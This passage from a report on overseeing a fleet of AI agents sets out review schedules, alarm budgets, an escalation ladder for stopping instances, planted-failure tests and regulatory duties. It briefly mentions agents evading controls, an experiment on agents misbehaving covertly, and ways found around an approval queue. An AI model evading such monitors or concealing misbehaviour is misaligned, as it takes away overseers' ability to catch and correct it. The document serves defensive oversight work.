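| Medium | 1.9 | 12.7 hours | 246 | 858 | 2,257 |
| High | 7.6 | 3.2 hours | 152 | 528 | 5,556 |
| Total | – | – | 720 | 2,507 | 8,403 |

Uniform review would cause more than three times as much expected harm with the same staff.

The weights are guesses, but the schedule still works reasonably well if one is fairly far off. If the true weight of medium-risk instances is 100 instead of 25, expected harm under the schedule is 5,080. The best schedule for the true weights would give 4,516, so the error raises expected harm by about 12%.

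Putting an instance in the wrong tier is worse than giving it an imprecise weight. If one instance with a weight of 400 is placed in the low-risk tier, its expected harm is 528, as much as that of the 20 correctly rated high-risk instances combined. The company should therefore spend more effort on sorting instances correctly than on refining the weights. Software can do much of the sorting by reading each instance's permissions.

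The company should also set aside 72 of the 720 reviews for random audits of unflagged work, spread evenly over all 1,000 instances. This raises expected harm only slightly, from 2,507 to about 2,524. There are too few audits to quickly catch one instance placed in the wrong tier, but they show how often instances in each tier actually fail.

### Setting the alarm budget

An overseer on alarm duty should be busy about 70% of the time. That leaves 14 of the 20 hours for handling alarms, or 84 alarms a day. That is about 34 per eight-hour shift, fewer than the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers approved more of the dangerous commands.

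With 200,000 actions a day, false alarms must stay below 84 a day, or 0.042% of actions. The actual limit is lower because correct alarms also take time to review. If 18 alarms a day are correct, only 66 can be false, or 0.033% of actions.

Even within this budget, the queueing formula gives an average wait of 23 minutes, so urgent alarms have to be answered first. The 20 hours also leave four hours a day with nobody on alarm duty, when overseers doing scheduled reviews have to answer alarms as well.

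Many monitors would exceed the budget. Anthropic's two-stage check, for example, wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, this fleet would produce about 800 false alarms a day if every block went to a person. The table shows how far the company would have to take each remedy if it used only that one.

| Remedy | What it would take to get from 800 alarms to 84, or to answer all 800 |
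|---|---|
| Second automated check | It clears about 90% of the false alarms |
| Fewer permissions | Instances lose the permissions behind about 90% of the false alarms |
| Fewer instances | The fleet shrinks to 105 |
| More staff | Alarms get about 190 overseer-hours a day instead of 20 |

A combination is more realistic. Suppose a second check clears 80% of the false alarms, leaving 160, and the company then removes some rarely used permissions that cause a third of the rest. That leaves 107 alarms a day, which need about 25 overseer-hours. The company could hire another overseer for the extra five hours, or it could take that time from scheduled reviews and raise expected harm by about 10%.

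Raising the monitor's threshold would also lower the number, with no immediate downside, but the company should first check how many real problems would no longer raise an alarm.

Some direct evidence supports sending people only selected cases. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues on AI agents that misbehaved covertly. At a false alarm rate of 1%, targeted escalation caught about 15% more of the misbehaviour than blanket human oversight did. That rate is more than 20 times the highest this fleet could handle, and the gain may differ at a lower rate.

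### Who may stop what

The deadlines in this escalation ladder are assumptions too. A company should set them by how fast its own instances can do harm.

| Situation | Who acts | What they may stop without asking | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor flags an irreversible action or an attempt to evade controls | Software | The instance | Before the action runs, or within seconds |
| A severe alarm reaches the queue | Any overseer on duty, who breaks off a review if necessary | The instance and any others it started | 5 minutes |
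| Stopping the instance is not enough | On-call engineer for the affected system | The tool or access key, and every instance that uses it | 15 minutes |
| A second instance shows the same fault | Shift lead | Every instance with the same model, instructions or tool, up to the whole fleet | 15 minutes |
| The team that runs the instance disputes the stop, or the fault has harmed outsiders | Duty manager from another team | Any instance, until the manager agrees to a restart | 1 hour |

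If nobody meets a deadline, software pauses the instance and passes the case to the next person on the ladder.

Each alarm should give the overseer enough information to decide quickly. In Jarmak's own fleet of agents, an escalation must include the outcome at stake, a question that a person can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation, and the reason the system can't decide by itself. Jarmak has not measured whether this format saves time or catches more problems, but it does address the complaint that approval requests contain too little information.

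A stop button may also not work. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions that needed human approval, and an audit later found ways around it. Some scripts kept running when a required component was missing. The company should reject a real request at every step of the ladder and confirm that the action does not run. It should repeat the test with the monitor switched off, and again with the approval service down.

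### Moving instances between tiers

Instances should move up a tier immediately and move down slowly. An instance that has caused an incident restarts in the high-risk tier, and others that share the suspected cause move up one tier until staff have found and fixed the cause.

Moving many instances to a higher tier at once leaves fewer reviews for each of the others. If all 130 medium-risk instances joined the high-risk tier, the original 20 would get 3.7 reviews a day instead of 7.6, and each low-risk instance would wait more than five days for a review. When a suspected cause affects that many instances, the company should pause them or restrict their permissions rather than move them up.

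A model update raises a similar problem, because it affects the whole fleet. Jarmak argues that a track record describes one configuration, so a new model, new instructions or new surrounding software reopens the question of how far to trust the instance. The company can limit the extra work by updating in stages. It could start by updating 50 low-risk instances and treating them as medium-risk, which would reduce the other instances' reviews by about 10%. The 50 would together get about 86 reviews a day, so 300 reviews would take three and a half days. If all 300 were clean, the company could rule out problems in more than about 1% of such reviews.

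That result would be weak evidence about the refund-processing instances, which do different work. They should get the new model last, after a separate trial on the medium-risk tier.

The company should recalculate an instance's tier before granting it a new permission. Good behaviour with the old permissions is weak evidence of how it will use the new one. In Jarmak's example, hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace the passwords and keys that other systems depend on. Jarmak also discusses a practitioner's proposal to let an agent act alone once people approve about 95% of its requests unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that figure.

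A clean record can rarely justify moving an instance out of the high-risk tier. To be 95% confident that fewer than one review in 10,000 would find a failure, the company would need about 30,000 clean reviews. At 152 reviews a day for the whole tier, that would take almost 200 days, and the model will probably have changed by then. A high-risk instance should therefore move down only when it loses the permissions that made it dangerous.

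### Planted failures and random audits

The company should plant about five harmless imitation failures a day among the scheduled reviews, or 150 a month, spread across all tiers and shifts. If overseers catch 120 of the 150, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 73% to 86%. Someone who does no reviews should write the cases, preferably by adapting real incidents, since invented failures tend to be too obvious. Overseers should treat every case as real until they have stopped the instance, or they may learn to assume that anything alarming is a test.

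Planted failures measure only whether people catch problems the company has thought of. Random audits can also find problems it hasn't anticipated. Jarmak recommends extra audits of the kinds of work where the monitor is likely to fail, with the results weighted by each kind's share of the fleet's work. Suppose refunds are 5% of the work but half of the audits, and auditors find problems in 2% of refund logs and 0.2% of other logs. The simple average is 1.1%, but the rate for the fleet is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.2%, or 0.29%.

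### Introducing the plan in random order

A stepped-wedge trial can show whether the plan works better than what the company did before, which neither of the previous methods can. It suits a company that intends to introduce the plan everywhere anyway. If 12 teams run the fleet, they all start with the old arrangements, and every two weeks two more teams, chosen at random, switch to the plan.

| Teams, in the order drawn | Weeks 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 | 11–12 | 13–14 |
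|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Old | New | New | New | New | New | New |
| 3 and 4 | Old | Old | New | New | New | New | New |
| 5 and 6 | Old | Old | Old | New | New | New | New |
| 7 and 8 | Old | Old | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| 9 and 10 | Old | Old | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| 11 and 12 | Old | Old | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

For each fortnight, the analysis compares teams that have switched to the plan with teams that have not. It also compares each team with its own earlier results. Because the order is random, managers cannot give the plan first to the most enthusiastic teams, whose results might have improved anyway.

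The main weakness is that the new arrangements always come after the old ones. Over 14 weeks, models improve, tasks change and overseers gain experience. The analysis has to adjust for these trends, and the adjustment can remove most of an apparent benefit, as it did for unexpected deaths in the Belgian trial of NEWS. A model update in week 7 is manageable if it affects all the teams equally. If it causes failures that only the new monitor can detect, the estimated benefit will depend heavily on when the update happened.

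Teams can also affect each other. The square-root rule would normally move reviews from low-risk teams to high-risk ones, so early adopters might improve at the expense of teams still waiting. To prevent this, each team should keep a fixed share of overseer time until the trial ends, even though the trial will then understate the plan's benefit. Overseers who work for several teams may also bring new habits to teams that have not switched, which has the same effect on the results.

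With only twelve teams, real incidents may be too rare to compare. Auditing 120 random logs per team per fortnight would give about 10,000 logs, but reading them would take more than eight overseer-hours a day. Planted failures would take less overseer time. Two per team per fortnight would give 84 cases under each arrangement, just enough in a simple comparison to distinguish an 80% detection rate from a 60% one. Adjusting for time and team makes the comparison less precise, so the company should plant at least four per team per fortnight.

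Teams at the end of the order wait 12 weeks for the plan, so the company should start by giving all teams the protections it already believes are necessary, such as automatic pauses before irreversible actions. The trial can then test the review schedule, the alarm budget and the escalation ladder.

### Measuring performance

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue rate | Failures stopped before serious harm, divided by all failures that could have caused it | Failures that nobody noticed drop out of the count |
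| Time to stop | Time from the first sign in the log until the last affected instance stops | A good median can hide a few very slow responses |
| Actionable share | Alarms that were correct and needed action, divided by all alarms | It can rise because a higher threshold misses more problems |
| Problems found only by audit | Problems in random audits that no alarm, scheduled review or user had revealed | Small numbers make it imprecise |

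The company needs the audits to interpret the rescue rate. Suppose that in one month, alarms, scheduled reviews and users reveal 40 failures that could have caused serious harm, and overseers stop 36 of them in time, for an apparent rescue rate of 90%. In the same month, 2,160 random audits, each covering one instance's work for one day, find six similar failures that nobody had noticed. The fleet does 30,000 instance-days of work in a month, so the audits imply about 83 unnoticed failures (95% confidence interval roughly 30 to 180). If nobody stopped any of those in time, the true rescue rate is about 36 out of 123, or 29%.

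The company should report both rates, because it needs them to decide whether to spend on better detection or faster escalation. In this example, overseers act well on what they see, so the money should go to detection. If the audits had found nothing and the first rate had been 50%, faster escalation would be the better investment.

### Checking the plan against official guidance

The most specific legal duties are in the EU's AI Act. According to *Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must monitor it based on the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider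 first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Most of this fleet would fall outside the high-risk categories, but a company with high-risk instances would have to add to the plan. The duty manager would need an up-to-date list of whom to notify, and the company would need storage for about 36 million logged actions. Someone on every shift would also have to be able to stop all the instances, because the duty is to suspend the system and pausing one instance may not be enough.

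Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, this should include interaction with other AI systems where relevant, so a provider whose instances exchange messages should monitor those messages too. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

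The start date of this duty is less clear. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex postpones the chapter containing Article 26 but not the one containing Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI built into certain regulated products. Yet the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until August 2028. A provider in this position should get legal advice rather than assume it has two more years.

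Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held workshops with more than 250 participants for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sets no requirements, though it points federal agencies to a separate memorandum on continuous monitoring. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. How often to monitor, who should do it and whether to base it on risk were still open questions, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A company therefore can't justify its review intervals by citing an accepted standard, so it should keep a record of the calculations and tests behind them.

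Singapore's guidance is closer to such a plan. Its framework for AI agents dates from January 2026, and Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports an update in May. The framework recommends introducing agents gradually based on risk and monitoring them continuously, with alert thresholds and failsafes, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* adds that organisations should audit whether human approvals are effective. Planted failures would test this directly. The stepped-wedge trial's random order conflicts with a rollout by risk, but the company could run the trial in the low-risk teams first and then repeat it in the others.

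In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on adopting AI agents. The guidance, as quoted by TinyFish, tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A company whose monitor produces 800 false alarms a day therefore has a reason to cut permissions or run fewer instances before raising the alarm threshold.
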